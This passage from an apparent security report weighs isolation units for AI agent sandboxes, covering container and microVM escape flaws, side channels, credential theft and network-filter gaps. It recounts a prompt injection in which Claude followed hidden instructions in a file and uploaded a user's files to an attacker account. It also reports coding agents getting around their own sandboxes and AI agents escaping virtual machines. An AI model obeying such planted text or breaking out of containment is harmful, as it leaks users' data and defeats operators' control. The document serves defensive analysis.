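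The account experiment has a similar limit. So and colleagues state that they designed the hard test to isolate the effect of wording, not to estimate how often misuse happens in practice. Their test with ordinary retrieval is more realistic, but it found zero cases in only 60 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. That rate would be far too high for a payroll system.

Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. With the owner tag at the end of the line, Grok 4.7 never misused the login, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 35 runs. The contamination study tested only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer model might ask what "last year" means, or it might follow saved notes more faithfully and repeat more of their mistakes.

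*FORGETMENOT* comes closer to real use because it examines commercial products, but its users are invented personas, so it can't give a rate for ordinary customers either. The memory experiments didn't vary the sandbox, and the network probe didn't run a model, so neither measures how many more errors or leaks occur with a disk shared across a tenant than with separate session environments when the same people do the same work.

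An operator could measure part of this on its own service with the comparison that Yang and colleagues used. It would rerun a sample of real requests with an empty memory and a clean disk, and look for answers that change. Running each request several times under both conditions would show how much the answers vary even when the starting state is the same. Clearing only the memory in some runs and only the disk in others would show which one had caused a change.

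## How well containers and microVMs hold under attack

Even if the operator has left no connection open between sessions, code in one session can reach another user's data by exploiting a flaw in the software or processor that isolates them. A session environment limits the harm from a hostile script only until the script breaks out. The script can then reach whatever else runs on the same host, which may include other customers' sessions.

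### What has to fail before code gets out

Code in a container may be able to take over the host's kernel, and with it every container on the host, if one of its system calls reaches a flaw in that kernel. Podala Narasimha therefore considers a single kernel flaw enough for an escape. Code can also get out through a flaw in the program that sets up the container, even if the kernel has none.

To escape a gVisor sandbox, code normally has to exploit two flaws. The first is in gVisor itself, and exploiting it gives the code control of only a process with few privileges and a restricted set of calls to the host. The second must be in a part of the host's kernel that those calls can reach. An attacker could skip the first step if an ordinary request made gVisor call the host in a way that triggered a flaw in the host's kernel.

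In their 2020 design of Firecracker, Agache and colleagues planned for an attacker who already controls the guest kernel. That attacker's next target is Firecracker itself, which they kept to about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU, the general-purpose program for running virtual machines, had over a million.

An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is still confined by restrictions that a companion program, the jailer, sets up before Firecracker starts. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) describes how the jailer gives the process its own view of files, its own namespaces, resource limits and an unprivileged user account, then drops its own administrator rights and hands over to Firecracker. Firecracker also limits itself to a short list of system calls, 24 in the 2020 design. The attacker is therefore in roughly the position of someone inside a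 very strict container, and still needs another flaw to control the host.

| Boundary | What normally has to fail first | What has to fail next | A route that skips a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, or the program that starts the container | Nothing | None needed |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | The host's kernel, through a restricted set of calls | A host flaw that gVisor's own calls trigger |
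| Firecracker | Firecracker's emulated devices | The jail, usually through a flaw in the host's kernel | A flaw in KVM or in the host's network code |

Researchers found flaws in both of Firecracker's layers in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports that an attacker could overwrite files on the host through a flaw in the jailer, which it calls a "second line of defense". A few months later AWS (2026) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's emulated devices, which Anthropic had reported. Someone with administrator rights in the guest could crash Firecracker or, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, possibly run code on the host. The flaw affected only users who had turned on an optional, faster way of connecting devices, which no AWS service used.

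The last column of the table matters most for microVMs. The host's kernel still does work for a guest in a microVM. Its KVM module lets Firecracker use the processor's support for virtual machines, and its network code forwards the guest's packets. Neither runs inside the jail, and a guest that can trigger a flaw in either can attack the host's kernel without first taking over Firecracker. Prasakis argues that code in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel, so a hostile agent would have to escape from the program that runs the virtual machine. That is right for system calls, but not for KVM or the network code.

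### What two microVMs on one host share

All microVMs on a host depend on the same host kernel and the same copy of KVM. They also run on the same processor, which can leak information between them even if the software has no flaws.

A processor keeps recently used data in caches and predicts which instructions a program will need next, so it can start them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache. Other code on the same processor can sometimes work out secret data from those traces by timing its own memory accesses. Such an indirect leak, called a side channel, lets an attacker read data but not take control of anything.

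Weissman and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, ran known microarchitectural attacks against Firecracker. They found that Firecracker added little protection, so isolation depended on the processor and the host kernel's settings. One attack threatened microVMs but not ordinary processes, and the defences AWS recommended at the time did not stop it. Another worked despite those defences, even with hyperthreading turned off, a standard precaution that stops two programs from using one processor core at the same time. These results are dated because they cover older processors and an older version of AWS's advice.

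*VMScape* (2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich, showed that newer hardware had similar problems. In the default configuration, code in a guest could read the memory of QEMU on the host because the processor did not fully separate the guest's predictions from the host's. The flaw affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD model, the researchers read 32 bytes per second. At that speed, reading a one-megabyte salary list would take almost nine hours, longer than an AgentCore microVM can run, but reading a 32-byte encryption key would take one second once the attacker had found it. Linux's developers changed the kernel to clear the predictions before the host's virtual machine software runs again.

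The researchers attacked QEMU, so the result doesn't apply directly to Firecracker. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which mostly holds that microVM's own data, so the same attack might expose less data of value to an attacker.

MicroVMs started from the same saved image can also generate the same secrets. AWS starts each Lambda MicroVM from a saved image, and other platforms do the same to save time. If a program in the image has already set up its random-number generator, every copy starts with the generator in the same state and produces the same "random" numbers. If the data-analysis service used such a generator to create a secret download link for each chart, a user at firm B could receive the same link as a user at firm A, or predict it, even though no code had crossed the boundary between their microVMs.

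Brooker and other AWS engineers showed in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) that microVMs started from the same snapshot can end up with the same random values, keys and identifiers. Linux has since added a way for the hypervisor to notify a guest kernel that it is a copy, so that the kernel can refresh its random number generator. This doesn't automatically refresh generators that programs keep in their own memory, such as the one in Python's `random` module. Python's `secrets` module gets every number from the kernel instead. The operator can avoid the problem by creating keys and identifiers only after the copy has started, and can test for it by starting two microVMs from one snapshot and comparing their first few random values.

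### Flaws that let code out of containers

In November 2025 the developers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and most Kubernetes systems, disclosed three serious flaws. An attacker who could influence a container's setup, for example through a hostile image or unusual folder settings, could make runc write to sensitive host files during start-up, and so take control of the host or crash it. The flaws were less useful to a script in a container that the operator had already started with fixed settings. A data-analysis service that only runs Python scripts in a standard container was therefore less exposed than a coding service whose agents build and start their own images.

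The flaws of spring 2026 were in the kernel, so they mattered for ordinary scripts too. AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free version of Linux, counted four flaws disclosed in about two weeks that let a local user become root. Becoming root inside a container doesn't always let a user escape it, but several of these flaws gave access to the kernel that all containers share.

A kernel flaw called Copy Fail let code change the kernel's in-memory copies of files. According to E2B, all containers on a host share these copies, so a change made in one container reached every other tenant on that host, while the files on disk still looked normal. In E2B's service, each microVM has its own kernel and its own copies, so an attack affected only the sandbox it ran in. E2B has an interest in making this comparison because it sells microVM sandboxes, but its argument follows from where the copies are kept.

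Another flaw, Dirty Frag, worked only if the system let ordinary users create certain network connections or set up their own namespaces, according to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026). A strict container can block both. AlmaLinux (2026) listed multi-tenant hosts, container build farms and machines that test code automatically as exposed, and warned that exploit code was already public.

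The forum post *Dirty Frag* tests the flaw in a container and in a Firecracker microVM. The code in the microVM started with more privileges but damaged only the guest's kernel, whereas the container exposed the host. An informal test of one flaw is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with E2B's account and with the design of the two boundaries.

In June, AlmaLinux (2026) described a flaw in the kernel's network code that could let an unprivileged user inside a container become root on the host. Among AlmaLinux's releases, the flaw affected only version 10 and its development edition. On an affected host, a script from firm B's marketing department could have reached every file in every container, even if the operator had given each session its own container.

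### Flaws that let a guest reach its host

Until recently, public escapes from virtual machines were rare. According to a forum post on Dirty Frag, only one had been publicly demonstrated in Google's reward programme for KVM flaws, which pays $250,000 for an escape from guest to host. But in 2026 researchers disclosed at least five flaws in Linux through which a guest could reach its host.

| Flaw | Where it was | Hosts concerned | What code in a guest could reach |
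|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | KVM | ARM processors | The host |
| Januscape | KVM | Intel and AMD processors | Root on the host, or a crash of the whole host |
| Zapscape | KVM | Intel and AMD processors, if guests may run virtual machines of their own | Root on the host |
| PwnEscape | The host's network code | Hosts that forward packets from guests' virtual network cards | Host memory or a crash; root in laboratory tests |
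| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM | AMD processors, if guests may run virtual machines of their own | Host memory |

*When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) calls ITScape the first publicly documented escape of its kind on ARM processors. Januscape followed in July. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that an untrusted guest could gain root access to its host. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* adds that an attacker could crash the host and every tenant's virtual machine on it. Such a crash could harm users in the middle of an analysis even if nobody read their data.

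Two of the flaws depended on nested virtualisation, a feature that lets a guest run virtual machines. According to the security company GajShield, attackers could reach Zapscape only if the operator had enabled nested virtualisation for untrusted guests. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single guest to read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, enough to hold the working data of many sessions.

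Nested virtualisation lets the operator give each untrusted script its own virtual machine inside a session, which makes the isolation unit smaller than the session. But on the operator's own KVM hosts, it also lets the guest use complicated parts of KVM that it couldn't otherwise reach. If the scripts don't need nesting, the operator can leave the feature off and start a separate microVM for each script directly on the host.

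### The flaw found through Vercel's bounty

PwnEscape is the most relevant of the five for agents because a researcher demonstrated part of it on a live service that runs agents' code. Vercel, a web hosting company, sells sandboxes that each run in a Firecracker microVM with its own guest kernel. A container inside the microVM holds the customer's code, but ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel as saying, "The microVM, not the container, is the security boundary". In August 2026, Vercel (2026) invited researchers to attack the sandbox for two weeks, offering up to $50,000 from a $1 million pool for a way to read or change another tenant's data.

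AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the flaw found through Vercel's sandbox bounty was in the host kernel's ordinary network code. A guest can attach instructions to each packet so that the host finishes some of the processing, and the host did not check those instructions properly. The faulty code was about 18 years old and present in every kernel AlmaLinux had ever shipped. The first accounts wrongly placed the flaw in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported on 5 October that Vercel's chief executive had confirmed a KVM flaw, and the technical details came out later that month.

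The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai showed on Vercel's live service from what he showed in a laboratory. On the live service, each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, for as long as the guest kept sending packets. If every packet returned new data, reading a gigabyte would take about 31 million packets, or roughly five minutes at an assumed 100,000 packets per second. It could take longer because the same memory may come back repeatedly. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown that they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

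Yibelo crashed hosts and gained root only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Some of them ran Firecracker. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* (2026) reported a demonstration that used the flaw to break out of Firecracker. Firecracker's small number of emulated devices and its jail did not prevent the breakout, because the flaw was in the kernel underneath both.

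An attacker first had to be running code in a guest. That requirement would protect most companies, but not a service for AI agents, where anyone who signs up gets a guest and an attacker without an account can get code into one through a hostile package. pwn.ai found nothing wrong with Vercel's configuration and considered it stricter than usual in the industry, so other platforms that forward guests' network packets through the same kernel code could have had the same weakness.

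The fix makes the kernel check the guest's instructions in five places before acting on them. Its author calls it a partial measure, and a fuller check would have to happen where packets enter the kernel. When the flaw became public, The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used it.

### Which neighbours a breach exposes

After a breach, the number of users exposed depends on which sessions the operator has placed on the host rather than on the isolation unit.

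Let u be the number of users in one environment, h the number on the host, and q the chance that a hostile session breaks through the boundary. The average number of users exposed by each hostile session is then at most:

(1 − q) × u + q × h

Suppose a host holds the sessions of 100 users, and a breakout exposes all of them. If each session has its own environment, a hostile session that doesn't break out exposes only 1 user. With a breakout chance of 1 in 1,000, the average exposure is 0.999 + 0.1, or about 1.1 users. With a chance of 1 in 10, it rises to 0.9 + 10, or 10.9. If 50 users share a tenant environment, the same two chances give averages of about 50 and 55. The chances are invented, but they show that a stronger boundary helps most when the unit is small. On this host, an operator who puts 50 employees in one microVM has already accepted half the exposure that a breakout would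 cause.

The formula counts users at one moment. An attacker who controls a host can wait for new sessions to arrive, so the number of affected users grows until the operator notices and rebuilds the machine. If the host's own credentials give access to other machines or to all customers' storage, the damage extends beyond that host.

To see the effect of placement, suppose the data-analysis service grows to 20 customers with 50 users each. All 1,000 users have a session open, and each host has room for 100 sessions.

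| Placement | Hosts needed | Users on a breached host | Customers on a breached host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions spread at random | 10 | 100 | Usually all 20 |
| Two customers grouped on each host | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| One customer on each host | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| The 100 riskiest sessions on a host of their own | 10 | 100, all with risky sessions | Up to 20 |

Spreading sessions at random uses every machine fully, but it puts a few sessions from nearly every customer on every host. One breach then exposes about five users at each of 20 customers, all of whom the operator has to inform. Grouping customers in pairs needs no extra machines and reduces the number of customers exposed by a breach to two. Each customer is then less likely to be affected by a breach, but one that does affect it can expose all of its users' data at once.

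If each customer has its own host, a breakout from firm B's session can't directly reach firm A's data. Customers also no longer share the caches and predictors that side channels exploit. In this example, separate hosts double the number of machines. They don't protect firm A's payroll department from a hostile script that comes from its marketing department, so the operator still needs session environments on each dedicated host.

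The operator also has to check what "dedicated" covers. A rented cloud server is often a virtual machine on hardware that the cloud provider shares among its customers. If a server runs only firm A's sessions, firm B doesn't share its kernel but may still share the physical processor. To keep firm B off the processor too, the operator has to rent a whole physical machine, as Vercel does for its sandboxes, and run only firm A's sessions on it.

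The service could also separate code by how likely it is to be hostile, by dedicating hosts to the riskiest jobs. It could send every job that opens a supplier's file or installs an unreviewed package to these hosts, and keep salary lists off them. An attacker who breached one would find other suppliers' files but no salary lists. This works best when the unit of isolation is the job, because a session often combines a risky file with a sensitive one.

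The operator can also sort jobs wrongly. If an attacker compromises a package the operator had reviewed and trusted, the hostile version starts on an ordinary host, next to the most sensitive data. The operator can combine the two approaches by giving the customers a breach would harm most their own hosts and sending everyone else's risky jobs to a shared set.

### The case for accepting shared hosts

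Many operators will answer that most customers don't need any of this. A microVM with few devices, a host that gets security fixes quickly and a processor with current protections may leave a risk small enough for ordinary business data. Their best evidence is that no account of PwnEscape mentions a victim and that a public challenge with a million-dollar pool produced no demonstrated theft of customer files. Companies are also still moving to microVMs. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how Replit, a coding platform with hundreds of millions of projects, rebuilt its sandboxes on microVMs for stronger isolation.

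Leaving out features does remove real flaws. The 2026 flaw in Firecracker's emulated devices could not affect anyone who had kept the default connection, and switching off nested virtualisation prevents attacks through Zapscape and the AMD flaw. Nanos similarly argues that a minimal system offers no way to reach ITScape, even though the flaw is real. But PwnEscape was in a function that nearly every guest needs, so an operator could have avoided it only by giving the microVM no network card. This is practical for a job that compares salaries using reviewed packages and needs no egress, and it protects the host as well as the data.

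Fast patching helps only once a patch exists. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw publicly on 3 October, and AlmaLinux offered patched kernels for testing on 16 October. This report earlier assumed that firm A has 5 hostile sessions a year. Twenty such customers would have 100 a year, or between three and four in those 13 days. Most hostile packages only steal passwords and don't carry a new kernel exploit, so the chance of a breakout would still have been low. It would have been much higher if a skilled attacker had targeted the service.

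AI makes the pace of discovery harder to predict. Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in finding PwnEscape, a flaw that human reviewers had missed for 18 years. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from traditional virtual machines, and recommends minimal virtualisation software and rapid patching. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix old flaws before attackers exploit them, but operators should expect more months like October until defenders have worked through the backlog.

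Session length also affects how fast the operator can patch. A new host kernel usually requires a restart, so the sessions on that host have to end or move first. If sessions last at most eight hours, as AgentCore's microVMs do, the operator can stop sending new ones to a host and restart it the same day. If they last up to fourteen days, the operator may have to interrupt someone's work or leave a known flaw open for two weeks.

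## Reported failures in which the sandbox held

Code can reach data without breaking out of its sandbox if it is allowed to use something that already provides access, such as a credential, an approved website or a folder that other programs read. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that a virtual machine can work as designed while hostile code sends private files out over an ordinary connection. A smaller isolation unit reduces what is inside an environment but not what the environment can reach, so it would have limited some of the reported failures and made no difference to others.

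### How code gets an execution role's keys

To use an execution role, a program needs keys, which are temporary credentials that AWS issues for the role. On AgentCore, programs get them in four steps:

1. The operator chooses an execution role when setting up the agent.
2. AgentCore obtains temporary keys for that role.
3. A metadata service offers the keys at a fixed address inside the microVM.
4. When a program needs a file from storage, it gets the keys from that address and signs its request with them.

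This arrangement saves developers from writing long-lasting passwords into their code. But the metadata service gives the keys to any program that requests them. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can get them. In the data-analysis service, a charting package could use the same keys as the agent. Turning off internet access doesn't block access to the keys, because the metadata service works in every network mode.

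Hadad (2026) found in *Cracks in the Bedrock* that the metadata service also didn't require a session token, which protects against outsiders who trick a web program into fetching an address for them. AWS has since fixed this. The token does little against hostile code already in the microVM, because that code can request one itself.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) found the same design in four AgentCore products: the runtime, a ready-made agent built on it, the code interpreter and the browser. The security company also reported that an insider with a single permission in the operator's AWS account can run commands as root in the microVMs of the runtime and the ready-made agent. These commands bypass the agent, so they don't pass through its model or safety filters. A developer at the data-analysis service who isn't allowed to open clients' files could use this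 permission to get the role's keys and open the files anyway.

Giving each session its own environment wouldn't have reduced this harm, because BeyondTrust's demonstration used a new session, which had the same role as every other session of that agent. BeyondTrust recommends denying the permission to everyone except a short list of approved identities. Operators may not realise how many people have it, because AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes it.

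Such misuse is also hard to notice. By default, AWS's audit log records when someone creates an agent or a code interpreter, but not when someone runs commands in one. Operators have to turn on more detailed logging to see who ran something and when. The commands themselves are in a separate log, which AWS creates automatically for the runtime but not for the code interpreter.

### One role for every session

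If the data-analysis service keeps all uploads in one storage bucket that every session's role can read, a malicious package in a session at firm B can use the role's keys to fetch firm A's salary list.

The table shows how many of the 100 users' files one hostile session could reach, assuming that an environment shared by a firm holds copies of files from all 50 of the firm's users.

| What the keys can fetch | One environment for each firm | One environment for each session |
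|---|---|---|
| All uploads in the service | 100 | 100 |
| All uploads from the user's firm | 50 | 50 |
| Only the user's own uploads | 50 | 1 |
| Nothing, because the backend copies the files in | 50 | 1 |

If all 50 colleagues at a firm have their files on the same disk, limiting the keys to one user still leaves the whole firm's files exposed. To reduce the number of exposed users from 100 to 1, the operator has to combine single-user keys with a separate environment for each session.

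The last two rows have the same numbers but don't offer the same protection. Code that holds keys to a user's uploads can fetch everything that user has stored, while a backend that copies files into the sandbox can limit the code to the file needed for the current question. Hostile code can also send the keys to an outsider, who can use them elsewhere until they expire.

Broad roles often come from default settings. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, examined AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore. The toolkit automatically created a role with access to resources across the AWS account. An attacker who took over one agent could use this role to start other agents, read or alter their memories, download their program images, and run code in any code interpreter in the account. Reading a memory required its identifier, but Unit 42 found one in a program image that the role gave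 access to.

If the operator of the data-analysis service had used this toolkit to create one agent for each firm, firm B's agent could have read the conversations of firm A's agent. Giving each session its own microVM wouldn't have reduced the number of users exposed. A custom role limited to firm B's resources would have reduced that number from 100 to 50, and a role limited to the session's user could have reduced it to 1.

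After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning to its documentation and said these roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS can fairly say the toolkit was meant for development. But an operator who later adds real customers to a prototype has to remember to replace the role, and the application works just as well if they forget.

### Keys for one user, or none in the sandbox

AWS advises operators to assume that an agent could use every permission it has. It also explains that an execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and that the runtime's settings offer no way to narrow them for a single request. Instead, a program can request temporary keys with a session policy attached. The keys then allow only what both the role and the policy allow:

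permissions of the temporary keys = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

For example, if the role can read all uploads but the policy allows access only to the payroll employee's folder, the temporary keys can read only that folder.

AWS's sample code requests these keys from within the agent. This limits an agent that makes mistakes, but hostile code in the same microVM can get the execution role's own keys from the metadata service and use them to request temporary keys without the policy. For untrusted code, the operator would do better to have the backend request the narrow keys and pass only those into the microVM. The execution role should then have few permissions, such as writing logs, and no right to request broader keys. On the second version of AgentCore's platform, the session context keys that AWS added in October can apply the limit to the role itself.

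AWS also recommends that an execution role have no more privileges than the users who can call the agent. This is hard to follow when 50 people share one role. If a contractor with access to three files can use the agent, the role should reach only those three files, which would make it useless to everyone else. If each user has separate keys, the operator can follow the rule without taking access away from anyone.

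According to BeyondTrust, operators can create AgentCore's code interpreter and browser without a role, which leaves no keys for hostile code to steal. The runtime always requires a role. The data-analysis service could run the agent in the runtime and the agent's scripts in a code interpreter without a role. The backend would then copy the files for each question into the interpreter.

Keys can also enter a sandbox by accident. Cloudflare describes a coding agent that clones a private repository, installs its dependencies and runs its tests. If the application puts an access token in the clone URL, Git saves the token with the URL in the repository's Git configuration. Any package that the tests load can then read the token. Cloudflare's snapshots also contain the token, so restoring a snapshot restores the token too.

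Separate session environments wouldn't have protected this token, because the agent and the package ran in the same session for the same user. Separate environments for each job could have protected it, with one job downloading the repository and another running the tests on a copy without the token. Whatever the isolation unit, a leaked token exposes every repository it can access, which could be a single repository or all 200 that a company has.

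Cloudflare recommends that code in the sandbox send its requests without a credential, and that a small program outside add the credential as each request passes through. Vercel's sandboxes can do the same. Tuttle explains that the host's firewall adds the credential only to requests for a chosen destination, and that the operator can restrict it further, for example to one URL path or to requests that submit data. Hostile code then can't copy the credential and use it after the sandbox has stopped.

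Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents theft, but hostile code can still use the key while the sandbox is running. If the key allows file deletion, a package can send a delete request and the firewall will add the key to it. The operator therefore still has to limit what the key permits.

### Data that leaves through an approved domain

Operators often restrict egress to an allowlist of domains that code may contact. The allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included the address of Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. Anthropic reports that outside researchers found a way to get data out through this address.

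A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account through Anthropic's file storage service. The virtual machine worked throughout, but the filter let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is better understood as a "capability grant", because the code can then use every function at that domain. The data-analysis service could have the same problem. If the operator allowed all of Amazon's storage service so that scripts could fetch uploads, a malicious package might send the files to someone else's bucket. Tuttle advises allowing a single bucket.

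To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that inspects requests on their way to the API. It lets through only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. Vercel runs its firewall on the host, which is safer if an operator expects hostile code to gain root access, because code with root access in the microVM can't modify the firewall there. Vercel's method of adding keys should also stop an upload like this one, since the firewall can replace the key in a request with the operator's own.

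In the Cowork case, a new environment for each session wouldn't have reduced the loss if every session had opened the same folder. Using a separate environment for each job, containing only the files for that job, would have reduced it. For example, if the folder held 200 files and the task needed 3, including the hostile one, the job's environment would have exposed 2 other files instead of 199.

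### Network filters with a gap

In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter of Vercel's sandboxes. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code could pass data through an approved server by using the way servers check digital certificates. The approved server then contacted the attacker's server, so the sandbox never connected to anything outside the allowlist.

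Vercel's filter reads the hostname at the start of an encrypted connection and checks it against a list of approved hosts. It doesn't decrypt ordinary connections that it allows, and it can't control what an approved server does next. Tuttle had warned two months earlier that a trusted service could become a relay.

AIR's co-founder said Vercel had told AIR it needed time to work out a fix. AIR knew of no attacks that used the flaw but couldn't rule them out. Until a patch is available, an operator can reduce the risk by allowing fewer destinations, or block all egress while code handles sensitive files.

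AgentCore's code interpreter has a "sandbox" network mode that uses no allowlist and was supposed to isolate code from the internet. Hadad found that code in this mode could still exchange data with outside servers through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Code can put a little data in the name it looks up, and whoever runs the servers for that domain receives it.

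BeyondTrust had reported the same problem to AWS in September 2025. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS released a fix in November and then withdrew it. AWS decided instead to document that this mode permits DNS lookups and to recommend a private network for customers who need stricter control. Operators who chose the mode in 2025 for its promised isolation therefore have to change their setup to get that isolation.

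An empty list of allowed domains doesn't always block all network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software, which didn't properly enforce its network limits if the policy named no allowed domains. Such a policy could therefore give less protection than one that allowed a single site. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

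Operators can test for simple gaps before they put real data in a sandbox. They can start one with the settings they intend to use, try to reach a server of their own that isn't on the approved list, and look up a name in a domain they control. These tests would have revealed the empty-list bug and the DNS path, but probably not a relay through an approved server.

Misconfigured connections can also harm people who have nothing to do with the service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems because someone had mistakenly connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox* mentions sandbox mishaps at OpenAI and Meta as well.

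When a network filter fails, the isolation unit determines how much data the code can send out. With the Vercel flaw, the DNS path or the empty-list bug, giving each session its own environment and keys limited to that session would cut firm A's loss from up to 50 users' files to one user's. A smaller unit does not protect outsiders, because code can attack another company's server from an environment of any size.

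The operator can go further by changing network access during a job. Vercel lets operators replace the network policy while a sandbox is running, and suggests opening the network to install packages and closing it before untrusted code runs. Because a package can run code during installation, the order should be:

1. Start an environment without any user files or keys.
2. Open access to the package registry and install the packages.
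3. Close all network access, including DNS.
4. Copy in the salary list and run the script.
5. Have a program outside the sandbox collect the chart, then delete the environment.

A hostile package can then use the network only while there is no data to steal, though it could still hide data in the chart or falsify the result. This arrangement works better for a single job than for a long session, because if the analyst asks for another package an hour later, the operator has to start a new environment or reopen the network while the salary list is present.

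Logs may not reveal a data leak. Anthropic notes that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The security software that companies run on employees' computers also can't inspect the contents of Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs later, but can't use them to stop an upload in progress.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox act on

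Coding agents need to change project files, which other programs on the developer's computer read. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven ways for four coding tools (Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity) to get around their own limits. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

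In one case, a Cursor editor extension automatically ran a Python interpreter from the project folder to check its version. The agent was allowed to change that interpreter, and the extension ran outside the sandbox. In other cases, the agent and the editor shared a settings file that named commands for the editor to run. In another, Docker, which runs with high privileges on the developer's computer, could do work for the agent that the sandbox would have blocked.

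The developers fixed five of the seven findings. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a hostile repository. That makes an attack harder, although programmers regularly download repositories by people they don't know. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this problem, but the fixes and published advisories support their main conclusion.

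Anthropic's Claude Code had similar flaws. Three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 described code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a settings file from a downloaded repository at start-up and ran a command that the file contained. Claude Code now reads and runs such settings only after the user has agreed.

A smaller isolation unit wouldn't have reduced the harm in the cases where an outside program ran a file from the project. Each case involved one developer's computer, and hostile code running outside the sandbox could reach whatever that developer could. If every job had its own sandbox but wrote to the same project folder, the editor would still have run the file. Moving the sandbox to a remote server wouldn't be enough either if the developer downloaded the project and opened it in the same editor.

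The remedy is to change how programs outside the sandbox treat the files. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for explicit approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. They also advise blocking the agent's access to privileged programs such as Docker unless it needs them.

The data-analysis service has no editor on its servers, but it may have a program that turns finished charts into preview images. Suppose this program runs in the backend, can read everyone's files, and has a flaw that a malicious chart can exploit. A hostile script could produce such a chart and give its author access to the files of all 100 users, even though each session has its own microVM. If the operator runs the preview program in a separate environment for each chart, with no keys, the same flaw exposes only 1 user. Against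 this flaw, a smaller isolation unit helps only if the operator also applies it to the program that reads the output.

Interactive charts carry a similar risk because they are web pages that run in the user's browser. Cloudflare warns that if an application shows such a page under its own web address, the page can use the visitor's login. A chart from a hostile package could then make requests as the payroll employee who opened it, or as an administrator with access to every account. Cloudflare advises serving these pages from a domain that the application doesn't use for anything else.

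### Disks that pass from one customer to the next

Data can also remain on disk after a sandbox is gone. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that researchers at Accomplish had found a flaw in Containers, the product underlying its sandboxes. Data left on disk by earlier workloads could become visible to a different customer. The sandboxes shared the underlying storage, so a customer could see the data without breaking out of a sandbox. Cloudflare has fixed the flaw.

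A smaller unit might not have reduced the total exposure. If every environment's disk went to another customer with its data intact, one tenant environment with files from 50 users would expose all 50 in one handover, and 50 session environments with one user each would expose the same number over 50 handovers. Session environments would still limit what any one recipient could see, and a disk that held one short job would contain less data.

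Operators can't easily check how a platform clears its disks, but they can ask whether it encrypts each sandbox's disk with a separate key and destroys that key when the sandbox ends, which would make any leftover data unreadable. They can also keep the most sensitive files in memory, provided the platform doesn't write that memory to disk when it suspends the sandbox.

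## What smaller units cost

With smaller units, the operator has to start and track more environments and keep more copies of the same software in memory. If the unit is a single job, the agent also has to reload its files and packages for every script. With snapshots, starting an environment now takes fairly few resources, so the largest remaining overhead is often an environment that sits idle while its user reads an answer or eats lunch.

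### Waiting for an environment to start

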